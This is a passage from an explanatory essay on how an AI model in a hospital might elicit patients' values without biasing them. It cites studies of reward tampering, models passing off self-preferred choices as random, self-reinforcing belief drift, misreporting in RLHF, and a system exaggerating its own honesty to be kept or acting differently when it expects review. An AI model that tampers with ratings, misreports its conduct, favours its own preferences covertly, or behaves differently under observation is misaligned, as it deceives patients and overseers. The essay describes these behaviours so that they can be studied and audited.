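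*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action an agent takes from the action it asks about. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. Suppose one action presses a button that adds 10 points to every rating. A standard agent credits those points to pressing the button. A decoupled agent credits them to whichever action it asked about, so on average no action gains an advantage. In a simulated 3D environment, standard agents learned to tamper with their ratings, while decoupled agents did not and still did their tasks well.

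The proof assumes that tampering changes all ratings by the same amount, so it would cover an assistant whose flattery made a patient rate every proposal two points higher. A leading question raises the rating of "wait until morning" in particular, so the proof doesn't apply to the kind of bias that matters most for dilemmas.

Separation also fails if the asker has preferences of its own. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had said they preferred in a separate conversation, though nothing in the task rewarded them for doing so. They mostly presented the choice as random, and the bias remained even when they had a clock tool they could have used to choose fairly. A language model that writes dilemmas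 could favour honesty or comfort in the same way, while describing its wording as neutral.

Fixing the questions in advance stops the assistant from choosing them, but it gives up the efficiency of active learning. A compromise is to fix the wording of a pool of dilemmas and the rule for choosing among them, such as expected information gain, so that only the patient's answers determine which dilemma comes next. The assistant's workload then can't affect the selection, although a wrong model can still lead to poor choices.

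The hospital can't easily correct what it fixes in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers would have to work out a great deal beforehand, including what counts as asking. But a hospital that discovers a missing value or a badly worded question will want to change the process, and if the assistant can influence the staff's decision, it can influence what it learns. The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify. For example, staff could make changes between patients, using evidence that the assistant did not select.

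### Auditing for drift

An auditor can look for bias without knowing any patient's true values, because correct updating makes a testable prediction. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use a related test on language models' reasoning. They record a model's belief at the start and end of its reasoning, then fit a line:

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

If the model updates correctly, its initial belief does not predict the direction of the change, so M is zero. A positive M means the model tends to become more confident in its initial belief. M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.10 on value-laden questions and 0.04 on forecasting questions. On the forecasting questions, where the true outcomes were known, higher values of M were associated with less accurate predictions.

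The test detects drift that depends on the starting belief, but to find drift that depends on the question, the hospital can randomly assign patients to different wordings and compare the assistant's average belief afterwards. With the response rates above, an assistant that mistakes the leading question for the plain one would end with an average belief of 66% in one group and 50% in the other. About 90 patients per wording would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group should get no question. Its average belief should match the others, and a mismatch would reveal an assistant that gains by not asking. The hospital should make the assignments itself, because if the assistant chose who got which wording, a difference might only reflect the patients it chose. Betley and colleagues' results give little reason to trust a model's "random" choices.

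A difference between the averages may mean that the model of the answers is wrong or that one wording changed the patients' values. To tell which, the hospital would have to measure those values again later. Equal averages don't prove fairness, because bravado could affect every wording equally. The Bayesian assistant in the doctor's example would also pass this test, even though its choice of question changed what happened to 20% of patients. The auditor should therefore compare the resulting decisions as well as the beliefs.

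### Respondents who misreport

Respondents can also bias the result. A patient has no reason to misreport if the assistant does exactly what their answers imply. But if the assistant averages the weight implied by the patient's answers with a typical honesty weight of 0.5, it will treat a patient whose weight is 0.7 as if it were 0.6. The patient can offset this by answering as if their weight were 0.9, which brings the average to 0.7.

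The temptation to exaggerate is greater when one policy covers everyone. Suppose five patients have honesty weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the ward adopts the average, 0.5. The patient at 0.6 can raise the average to 0.58 by claiming a weight of 1. The heart transplant policy also used average weights, so it would be open to the same exaggeration. If the ward used the median instead, the false claim would leave it at 0.5. This patient could change the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which would move it further from their true weight.

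Medians don't solve the general problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies methods that learn one policy from several people's comparisons. It shows that, in the worst case, a single person who misreports can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. With k people, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or 20% for five patients. The proof treats learning as a vote and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

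Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the policy can achieve every combination of levels on the different features. Their method takes the median of people's estimated weights and allows for uncertainty in them. It leaves only a small incentive to misreport, which shrinks as each person answers more questions. But dilemmas arise because serving one value rules out serving another, so the assumption will often fail when three or more values compete. Other researchers have designed payments that reward honest answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these often impractical, and a hospital could hardly charge patients according to their preferences. None of these methods corrects an honest mistake, such as a patient wrongly predicting how they will feel at night.

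An AI respondent's reward is easier to control. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee whose decisions all go to an infallible video check. If the referee earns a reward for each correct call, the best strategy is to say what they believe. But an agent that learns how its checker makes mistakes may do better by exploiting them.

The hospital has no infallible record of the night line's values, but it can ask the system to forecast its own conduct and compare the forecast with recorded calls. A suitable reward is 1 − (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if the night line tells the caller the truth and 0 otherwise. If the night line expects to tell the truth 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% earns 0.79 on average, and a forecast of 100% earns 0.70. The honest forecast therefore earns only 0.09 more. If looking perfectly honest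 makes the hospital more likely to keep the system, and the system values that at more than 0.09, it will do better by exaggerating. An honest forecast may also be inaccurate, since models are bad at predicting their own behaviour.

A steady exaggeration would do little harm, because a listener who had learned its size could subtract it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models in a game in which they reported a number to a listener whose interests differed from theirs. By default, the models exaggerated in this way, adding their own bias to the true number. When told how many categories to use, the stronger models could work out the vaguer messages that game theory recommends. Sending those messages would usually have lowered their scores, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would do when vagueness would raise their scores.

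The hospital could make the same subtraction if the night line always claimed to be 20 percentage points more honest than its recorded calls showed, but not if the night line exaggerated only when it suspected a test, or behaved differently on calls it expected the hospital to review.
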